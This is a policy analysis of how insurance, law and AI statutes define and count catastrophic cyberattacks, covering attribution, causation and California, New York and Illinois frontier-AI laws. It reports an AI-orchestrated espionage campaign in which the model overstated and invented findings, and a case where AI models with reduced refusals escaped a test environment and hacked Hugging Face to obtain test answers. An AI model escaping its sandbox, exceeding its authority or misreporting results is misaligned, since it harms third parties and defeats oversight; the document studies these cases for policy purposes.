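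Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, have long used "hours clauses" to limit what counts as one disaster. The insurers Covéa and Markel had contracts that paid only when their losses exceeded £10 million "per catastrophe" and let them add up only losses that occurred within 168 hours (one week). Neither contract defined a catastrophe, as Keoghs' *Covid 19 a catastrophe for reinsurers* notes, so English judges had to define it when the companies claimed for Covid-19. According to HFW's *Reinsurance catastrophes and hours clauses*, a catastrophe in these contracts did not have to involve physical damage or be sudden and violent. BCLP's *The Covid 19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* adds that it did not have to pass the "unities test", which lawyers use to decide whether losses come from one "event" by checking whether they share a time, place, cause and purpose.

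A one-week clause suits a storm better than a cyberattack, since malware can spread in an afternoon and stop a factory for a month. *Cyber catastrophes explained*, from Kovrr, a company that sells risk models to insurers, proposes basing the window on the one to six months that such an attack typically takes to unfold, but that range is too wide to settle many disputes.

The number of events each party prefers also depends on the contract. If a policy has a deductible for each event, the claimant wants the losses counted as one event, so that it pays the deductible once. If the policy has a cap for each event, the claimant wants them counted as several. In April 2026, an English judge resolved a dispute over about $61 million in Covid cancellations by giving the word "event" in one clause its ordinary causal meaning, according to Insurance Business' *Single treaty word triggers $61 million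 dispute in Lloyd's reinsurance ruling*.

Catastrophe bonds, which pass an insurer's extreme losses to investors, raise the same problem. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists six cyber deals from 2023, five of which pay per occurrence. Artemis describes one that was due to cover part of the insurer Beazley's losses between $500 million and $800 million from a cyber event. Beazley would collect the full amount of the bond if it lost $1.2 billion in one event, but nothing if it lost the same sum in three events of $400 million.

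### CrowdStrike: a catastrophe without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Flights stopped and hospitals cancelled operations. Estimates of the economic loss ran to billions of dollars, and PCS expected at least $250 million in insured losses, according to Carrier Management (2024). PCS designated the outage a cyber catastrophe, although it was not an attack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre placed it in Category 3, above MOVEit and the ransomware attack on Synnovis.

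Including accidents makes sense for an insurer whose policies cover both accidents and attacks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, also defined "cyber incident" to cover malicious and non-malicious causes, because most financial authorities already used the term that way. But a threshold for cyberattacks should exclude accidents, however large. If an AI model wrote a faulty update and nobody intended harm, the result might be a disaster and might need its own rule, but it would be little evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

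The outage is still good evidence about how large an attack could become. It did so much damage because many organisations ran the same program, and that program had enough access to crash the whole machine. Westchester, an insurer, calls a risk "systemic" if it could affect many clients because they have something in common, and "catastrophic" once it causes large losses for many of them.

An event can reach many organisations without being catastrophic. MOVEit reached thousands and barely affected Britain's economy. The Cyber Monitoring Centre calls the M&S and Co-op attacks "narrow and deep" because they cost a few companies a great deal, whereas CrowdStrike cost a very large number of businesses far less each. When it published that comparison, the Centre had yet to see a British event that was both broad and deep. An attacker's skill affects both breadth and depth, but a widely shared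 component can be enough to make an attack broad, so a simple exploit for a security program on millions of computers could do more damage than a brilliant one for a program that hardly anyone uses.

### SolarWinds: an intrusion that stopped nothing

Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed the updates in 2020. The spies then explored a much smaller number of networks, including those of US government departments. They took information and left the systems running.

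This is one operation if attacks are grouped by attacker or malware. But the number is uncertain if they are grouped by victim, because an estimator has to decide whether a customer counts as a victim if it installed the backdoor but no spy ever used it.

Whether espionage should count toward a threshold for catastrophic attacks is harder to decide. The argument against counting it is that the threshold measures harm, and espionage that damages nothing causes mainly clean-up costs. The Cyber Monitoring Centre would count little besides those costs. The argument for counting it is that intruders could use the same access to erase data. Chubb lists SolarWinds and NotPetya as examples of the same kind of event, since both came through trusted software, although the attackers chose to spy in the first and destroy data in the second.

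SolarWinds is therefore best treated as one attack with modest measurable damage, which would probably fall below a damage threshold. But it should carry as much weight as NotPetya in a capability threshold, because a model that could carry out SolarWinds could already do most of what NotPetya required.

### One event of $1.2 billion or three of $400 million

In the logistics example, one group uses one flaw to attack 300 firms in three waves over two months. If the $1.2 billion in losses is spread evenly, the rules give these results.

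| Counting rule | Number of attacks | Size of each | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacker | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Same vulnerability | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Same malware, if the group changes it for each wave | 3 | $400 million | No |
| Ninety days from the first discovery, if victims notice at once | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| One week, if each wave fits within a week | 3 | $400 million at most | No |
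| Same victim | 300 | $4 million on average | No |

Under the one-week rule, the counted loss per wave may even be less than $400 million, because the rule would exclude whatever customers and suppliers lose after the seventh day.

Counting the campaign as one attack seems right. The group planned it as a whole and needed only one flaw. If each wave counted separately, an attacker could stay below any threshold by pausing between waves. One objection is that the first wave warns the remaining firms. Under Chubb's categories, the first wave exploits an unknown flaw, while later waves may exploit a known one that firms have failed to patch. Chubb gives its clients 45 days to patch a published flaw and then makes them bear a growing share of the loss. By the third wave, some victims might have missed that deadline. Their delay is a good reason to share the loss differently, but not to count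 the waves as separate attacks.

The answer is less clear if three unrelated gangs each carry out one wave. Grouping by attacker gives three events of $400 million each. But if a model found the flaw that all three gangs used, one discovery led to the whole $1.2 billion, and a threshold meant to identify dangerous models should account for that.

The campaign might not count at all under insurers' definitions. If insurers pay 40% of the firms' own losses, as in the earlier calculation, the insured loss is $120 million, less than half of what PCS requires. Houston Casualty's clause would apply only if a single insurer covered more than half of the 300 firms. These definitions protect insurers from many claims at once, so a legislator who borrowed one would not be measuring the harm to society.

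### Many small attacks added together

AI could also cause large losses through crimes that are each too small to attract attention. Suppose one gang uses a model to defraud four million people online of $300 each. The total is again $1.2 billion. Now suppose 40,000 unrelated criminals use the same model, and each defrauds 100 people of $300 each. The total and the number of victims are the same, but no one coordinates the frauds.

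The MOVEit settlement by Bank of America and EY works out at about $12.50 per person. If all 90 million people affected by the MOVEit attack received as much, the total would be about $1.1 billion. A settlement is a poor measure of loss, but if each person's claim were compared with a threshold separately, none would come close to that figure.

The single gang is the easier case because it runs one operation, even though automation has allowed it to rob people one at a time instead of attacking a bank. American securities rules take a similar approach. They define a cybersecurity incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). A listed company may have to disclose such a series even if none of the occurrences would matter to investors by itself, according to the National Law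 Review.

The argument for adding up the losses caused by the 40,000 unrelated criminals is that the same model enabled all the thefts. The victims lose as much as they would if the thieves were working together. The model's developer may also be the only organisation that can see the whole pattern, and one change to its safeguards could affect every user. If each fraud is counted separately, the developer could enable $1.2 billion of theft without approaching a threshold.

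The argument against counting the frauds as one attack is that a shared tool is a weak connection. Criminals also share email services and telephone networks, and any popular service would pass $1 billion in a year if the crimes committed with it were added up. A mediocre model with many users could cross the threshold while a far more dangerous one with few users stayed below it. The harm also differs in kind, because four million losses of $300 don't close a port or a hospital, and banks and police have time to respond as the frauds increase. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* reports that the US securities regulator stopped short of adding up everything, dropping a proposed requirement for companies to disclose immaterial incidents in aggregate.

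The better rule is to add up small crimes when one person or group directs them, and not to count unrelated crimes toward the threshold for a single attack. The total harm from unrelated crimes still matters, and a legislator could set a separate limit on how much a model increases losses each year. That limit could not apply to total losses, because online fraud already costs far more than $1 billion a year.

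## Who carried out an attack and how much the AI contributed

Adding up all the losses that one attacker caused requires attribution, or establishing who the attacker was. A threshold for AI models also requires an estimate of how much the attack depended on the model. Investigators can know one without the other. In the logistics example, police could arrest the whole gang and still not know whether it could have carried out the attack without the model. Or the model's provider could find records of the model locating the flaw, but in an account opened under a false name.

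### Evidence for attribution

To identify an attacker, investigators look at infrastructure (the servers, domain names and accounts the attacker uses), code, behaviour and secret intelligence. Attackers often rent or hijack their infrastructure, so a server seldom leads straight to a person, but it may match a server used in an earlier operation. Shared code can also link two operations, although different attackers may use the same tool, as they did with EternalBlue.

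Behaviour includes an attacker's choice of targets, habitual techniques and working hours. Anthropic relied partly on such evidence when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a spying campaign in 2025. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because anyone can imitate them. Klein said there was other evidence that he couldn't disclose, which is common in attribution. Intercepted messages or an informant may provide the best proof, but publishing it would reveal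 how a government obtained it.

AI could make behavioural evidence less useful. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers' techniques will converge as they hand more work to AI agents, so investigators will no longer be able to recognise a group by its habits. The paper describes AI agents imitating five known hacking groups, including Russian, Chinese and North Korean ones, against AI defenders on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This is a reason to expect the problem, but it doesn't show that real investigations have already been affected.

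An attack's first appearance can also mislead people about who carried it out. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, like criminal malware, and infected Russia's largest oil producer, which seems odd for a Russian operation. The White House publicly blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, in a statement cited in JD Supra's *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory*.

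Analysts usually state how confident they are when they attribute an attack. Kroll, a consultancy working for Merck's insurers, concluded "with high confidence" that people acting for Russia had "very likely" orchestrated NotPetya. "Very likely" is a probability, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst can have low confidence that something is very likely if the evidence points one way but comes from a single doubtful source.

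### What turned on NotPetya's attribution

Merck's lawsuit shows how much money can depend on who carried out an attack. Its 26 property insurance policies provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible, and it claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya, according to Carrier Management. Most insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that Merck settled with many of them but that eight did not settle. Those eight disputed $699 million of cover.

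The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will, so Russia's involvement would have been enough to release them from paying. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected this reading in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). It held that the exclusion required military action and didn't cover an attack on a civilian accounting-software company and its civilian customers, whether a government or a private actor carried it out. The parties disagreed about who had carried out NotPetya, but the courts never had to decide.

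One of the precedents cited in the judgment supports the same point. During the Vietnam War, a flare from an unidentified aeroplane burned down a milk plant near Saigon. The court in that case applied a war exclusion without knowing whose plane it was, because someone had obviously dropped the flare as part of a military operation.

K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) describes the Merck ruling as the first by an appeal court on whether a war exclusion covers a state-sponsored cyberattack. Insurers responded by proposing new exclusions. If a new clause explicitly excludes state-sponsored attacks, courts will have to decide whether a state sponsored the attack, which they avoided deciding in Merck's case, and the insurer will have to prove that one did.

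Legislators can avoid the difficulty by writing a damage threshold that applies regardless of who the attacker was. They still have to address how much the AI contributed, because a threshold for AI models has to connect the damage to a model.

### Who holds the evidence about the AI

Many attackers use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and which customers access through an account. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), this splits the evidence between the victim and the provider. The victim can see what an intruder did on its network, but not which model or account was behind it. The provider has the customer's requests and the model's answers, but can't see what the customer then did with those answers. Linking an attack to a model and an account therefore requires combining both sets of records.

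When an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has logs of what he did. Investigators then have only the traces on the victim's network, unless they seize the attacker's machine. An open-weight model does produce logs when a hosting company runs it for customers, so the evidence available depends on who runs the model.

Attackers can also combine models. Chocron and colleagues mention one person who used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Neither company's logs would be enough to work out how much each model contributed.

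The same paper proposes a way to connect an attack to an account. An investigator plants a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference number, in something the attacking agent will read, and asks the provider to search its logs for that marker within a short period. Because an attacker might filter out odd strings, the marker can instead be a combination of details that the agent needs for its task. The method works only while the agent is active, and only if its model calls pass through a provider that cooperates. Providers may also delete their logs after a time, so if attribution takes as long as it did for NotPetya, the records of the AI's contribution could be gone before investigators know which provider to ask.

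*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE's catalogue to classify the techniques found in a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations. Such data can show how attackers use AI, but even a large collection can't show how often, because it leaves out attackers who used another company's model or weren't detected.

### GTG-1002: how much of the work the model did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese spying campaign in which a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that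 was roughly the number targeted.

Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic bases its estimate partly on speed. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, too fast for a person to have ordered each one.

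The speed is good evidence that the operation was automated, but ordinary scripts are fast too. In CyberScoop's article, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps defenders look for the group, but the 80–90% figure still rests on logs that only Anthropic holds. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also reported doubts about the figure.

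The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Before the campaign began, people had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Claude also created extra work for the hackers, who had to check its results because it often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

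Someone could know exactly what share of the work the model did and still not know how much difference it made. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the model. A state agency can probably find ten hackers, in which case the model saved it labour and the spying might have happened anyway. A gang of two might not be able to carry out the attack at all without the same help.

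Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model when it could build its own, and she speculated that the hackers wanted to be noticed. If the group did have a good alternative, Claude could have done 90% of the work and still made little difference to the outcome.

### Tests of causation

Courts have several ways to decide whether something caused a loss. Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. This works well if the logistics gang could have found the flaw only with that model. It works badly if the gang had two models that both found the flaw, because the attack would have gone ahead with either one alone and so neither counts as a cause.

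The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. American courts have dealt with it by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. Under that test, both of the gang's models could count as causes, but a model that only corrected the spelling in the ransom note would not. However, "substantial" has no fixed meaning, so two judges can disagree about a model that did a useful but unremarkable part of the work.

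English courts sometimes ask whether something made a material contribution, meaning more than a trivial one. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after breathing dust from two sources, only one of which involved a breach of duty by his employer. He couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the breach. The House of Lords still held the employer liable, because that dust had contributed materially to the disease. Damage from a cyberattack can build up in a similar way, with each stolen password giving access to a few more machines.

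Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the other tools available. Courts examine a particular loss after it happens, but a developer can estimate uplift before release by giving some testers the model and others only the other tools. The result depends heavily on which tools the second group gets.

### The baseline moves

A fixed date is one possible baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "net new" outcomes, which could be judged, for example, against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also uses 2021 tools as the baseline, but its cyber thresholds don't specify a year.

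A model's contribution can look much smaller when it is compared with whatever else is available today than when it is compared with the tools of a fixed earlier year. Suppose a gang's chance of success is 10% with the tools of 2021, and six successive models each add five percentage points, raising it to 40%. The sixth model adds five points over the fifth, but 30 over the tools of 2021. All six developers can therefore truthfully report a small uplift, even though the chance of a successful attack has quadrupled.

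But a fixed baseline becomes less informative as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a present-day model finds it, the rating is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

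Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that a technique counts as severe on this scale only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. A flaw such as Log4Shell can therefore be rated zero even though an attacker who finds an unpatched system can use it to do a great deal of damage, with or without the model.

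A baseline stays current only if someone keeps measuring what other models can do. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, proposes that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and test it against models from across the industry. A single developer would find this harder and would benefit from finding that its rivals' models were just as dangerous.

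The right baseline for measuring an AI's contribution depends on the decision. A developer considering a release should ask what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. A court judging an attack should compare the AI with the tools available on the day of the attack, since a scanner released later couldn't have helped the attacker. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has increased the danger needs a baseline fixed at a date before these models existed.

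### Is 75% of $1.2 billion over the threshold?

Suppose the logistics gang had a 10% chance of success without the model and a 40% chance with it. If 100 identical gangs tried without the model, about 10 would succeed. With the model, about 40 would. Of those 40 successes, 30 happened only because of the model, so the AI's share is

(0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 75%.

Applying this to the $1.2 billion loss gives $0.9 billion, which is below a $1 billion threshold. These figures are invented to illustrate that the result depends on the baseline.

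| What the gang would have used instead | Chance of success without the model | AI's share | Damage due to the AI | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 5% | 87.5% | $1.05 billion | Yes |
| Today's tools, without AI | 10% | 75% | $0.9 billion | No |
| An older model | 30% | 25% | $0.3 billion | No |
| A rival's equally good model | 40% | 0% | $0 | No |

Nobody can observe these probabilities, because the attack happened once, with the model, and investigators can't rerun it without it. They could estimate the probabilities by running trials on a cyber range, but small trials give rough estimates. If 2 out of 20 teams succeed without the model, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Even if the 40% chance with the model were exact, the AI's share would lie between about 21% and 97%, and the damage due to the AI between about $250 million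 and $1.16 billion.

The formula also assumes the model never turns a success into a failure. The invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign suggest it sometimes might. If the model would mislead 5 of the 10 gangs that could have succeeded on their own, then 35 of the 40 successes depended on it. The share of successes due to the AI rises to 87.5%, and the damage due to it rises to $1.05 billion. The 75% is therefore the minimum share for these two probabilities.

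The model can also increase the damage a successful attack does. Without it, a successful gang might have reached only 100 of the 300 firms and caused $400 million of damage. The average damage per attempt would then be $40 million without the model (10% of $400 million) and $480 million with it (40% of $1.2 billion). On these figures, the AI's share of the $1.2 billion is 92%, or $1.1 billion.

Each model's share is harder to determine when several models could have done the job. If the gang could choose between three equally good models, each one's share is zero compared with the other two, although together they account for 75%. Dividing the 75% equally gives each developer $300 million, so each one falls further below the threshold as more companies sell dangerous models.

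Courts rarely divide harm in this way. In an ordinary civil case, claimants can recover their whole loss if they show that something more likely than not caused it, and nothing if they don't. A 75% share would meet that standard, so the whole $1.2 billion would count. One exception is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug recover from its makers in proportion to each company's market share, because the women couldn't prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. A similar rule might suit an attack in which investigators know that the gang used an open-weight model but can't tell which one.

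The ordinary legal approach is better for deciding whether a single attack passes a threshold, because the 75% expresses doubt about whether the model made the difference, which doesn't make the disaster smaller. The fraction is more useful in forecasts that cover many attacks, where it estimates how many would not have happened without the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and caused hardly any measured damage. The company announced the breach on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the company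 thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the attack traffic would have led Hugging Face to OpenAI. Attribution was quick because OpenAI had noticed unusual activity on its side and the two companies connected their investigations, whereas a criminal gang would not have come forward.

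Outsiders have an unusual amount of evidence about the AI's contribution to the Hugging Face hack, far more than they had for GTG-1002. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 37-page technical account and that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI commissioned that analysis and limited it to the events of 7–13 July, so it isn't a fully independent history of the incident.

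No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody at OpenAI would have attacked it if the models hadn't. The chance of this attack without the models was therefore practically zero, which makes the AI's share 100%. OpenAI's staff were also a cause because they set up the test and reduced the models' refusals. Both can pass the but-for test, since a loss can have several necessary causes.

Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's statement doesn't estimate the financial cost, and the known harm is mostly the work of investigation and repair.

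The breach therefore falls far below a $1 billion damage threshold, even if all the damage is attributed to the models. It also differs from the CrowdStrike outage, in which nobody intended harm either, because the models broke into systems without permission. As with SolarWinds, a capability threshold can consider the damage that the same access would have made possible. OpenAI said it would review the incident under its Preparedness Framework.

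## How laws define a catastrophic cyberattack

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Each law needs a short definition of which losses count, what makes them one incident and how much the AI must have contributed. California legislated first, and the other two states adopted almost the same definition. California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it. The EU's definition has no monetary threshold. Small differences in wording determine whether the $1.2 billion logistics attack counts as a catastrophe.

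### SB 1047: $500 million and critical infrastructure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its term for a catastrophe was "critical harm", which for cyberattacks meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" itself or provide "precise instructions" for doing so.

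Critical infrastructure meant systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, health or safety in California. A payment system for hospitals, like Change Healthcare's, would probably have qualified, but a car factory probably would not, even though the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost far more than $500 million. The requirement for precise instructions is also hard to apply to the logistics gang. A model that gave the gang a working exploit and steps for using it would meet the requirement, but one that only pointed out the flaw might not.

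Two broader categories could have covered harms that this one did not. One covered $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The other covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill's definitions included neither "damage" nor "mass casualties", so courts would have had to decide whether a customer's lost sales counted as damage and how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

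An earlier version of SB 1047 contained an uplift test, which counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, objected that an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. Similarly, an uplift test might not count an agent's break-in at a power company, even if the agent acted on its own, because a skilled team of people could have done the same.

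The committee replaced the test with an exemption for information that the public could find elsewhere. It admitted the exemption was imperfect, since information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text exempted only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model.

The duties were heavy. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out what a developer had to do before release:

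1. Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
2. Record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.
3. Take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards.
4. Take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model.

Victims and providers each hold only part of the evidence, and the fourth duty would have helped with that. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

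Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53: fifty people or $1 billion

Newsom then convened a working group led by three academics and policy experts, and legislators based a narrower bill on its report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster arising from a single incident. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. During the incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

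- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count toward the 50, so the two patients who suffered lasting harm after the Synnovis attack could be included. The limits for casualties and property damage apply separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both.

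In July 2025 the bill was much broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the damage could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model only had to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", however closely people directed it. The logistics attack easily fits that version because it was one scheme and the model assisted in it. By September, legislators had removed "scheme", "course of conduct" and "assist". The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also broadened the bill in one way, by lowering the required number of victims from more than 100 to more than 50.

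Legislators also changed the description of the losses, from damage to "rights in money or property" in the July version to damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property in the final law. Erased data is probably intangible property, and stolen money is clearly a loss of property. But a supplier that sells less for two months has lost income it expected to earn, and American courts often distinguish such losses from damage to property. On a narrow reading, most of the $900 million that the logistics firms' customers and suppliers lost would not count. A lawyer could argue for a broad reading by citing the committee's September analysis, which still uses the older phrase to explain the definition. This suggests that the committee didn't consider the new wording an important change.

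The law excludes one kind of loss explicitly. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count, which avoids double counting.

SB 53 also exempts harm caused by information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This settles part of the argument about baselines, because a developer can compare its model's answers with what a search engine finds but can't excuse them by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. The exemption covers only information, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses a published exploit to attack 300 firms.

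Lawful activity of the US federal government is also exempt. If an American agency used a model in a lawful offensive operation, the damage would not count, but damage from a Russian operation like NotPetya could.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't ban the release of a model that poses such a risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

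Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, a cap of at least $10 million for a covered model, and up to 30% for repeated violations.

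The damage threshold therefore works differently in the two bills. Under SB 1047, a developer that misjudged the risk could have released a model illegally. Under SB 53, the threshold mainly determines which risks a company has to assess and which disasters it has to report.

### Where the figures came from

The committee's September analysis explains why SB 53 covers these kinds of conduct. The working group had advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of conduct once required expert knowledge. For example, launching a large cyberattack used to take a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the vulnerabilities.

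That explanation justifies the choice of harms but not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It does not derive them from past attacks, the size of California's economy or a level of tolerable risk. The figures are best understood as round numbers that legislators could agree on.

Doubling SB 1047's $500 million threshold to $1 billion makes no difference for the largest known attacks, since NotPetya, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover all exceed both sums. It matters for smaller attacks such as those on Marks & Spencer and Co-op, estimated at £270 million to £440 million, or very roughly $360 million to $600 million. That range includes $500 million but is well below $1 billion.

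SB 1047 would also have adjusted its damage threshold for inflation every year, but SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold. With 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the threshold will gradually fall in real terms unless legislators change it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

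### New York and Illinois

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the same source. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a definition of catastrophic risk that matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the condition about a lack of meaningful human oversight and the exclusion of share values.

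The duties are somewhat stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. In the logistics case, the developer could blame the gang, the maker of the flawed program or the firms that were slow to patch it.

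Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two states' laws. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

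The main addition in Illinois is an independent audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's committee had proposed audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them from SB 53. An outside auditor can reveal whether a company interprets the definition in its own favor, but can't make the definition clearer.

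All three states allow for federal rules. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a wider provision, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as also covering risk mitigation and audits. A federal rule with a much higher damage threshold would be unlikely to qualify, because it would require developers to report fewer incidents.

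### The EU: cyber offence without a sum of money

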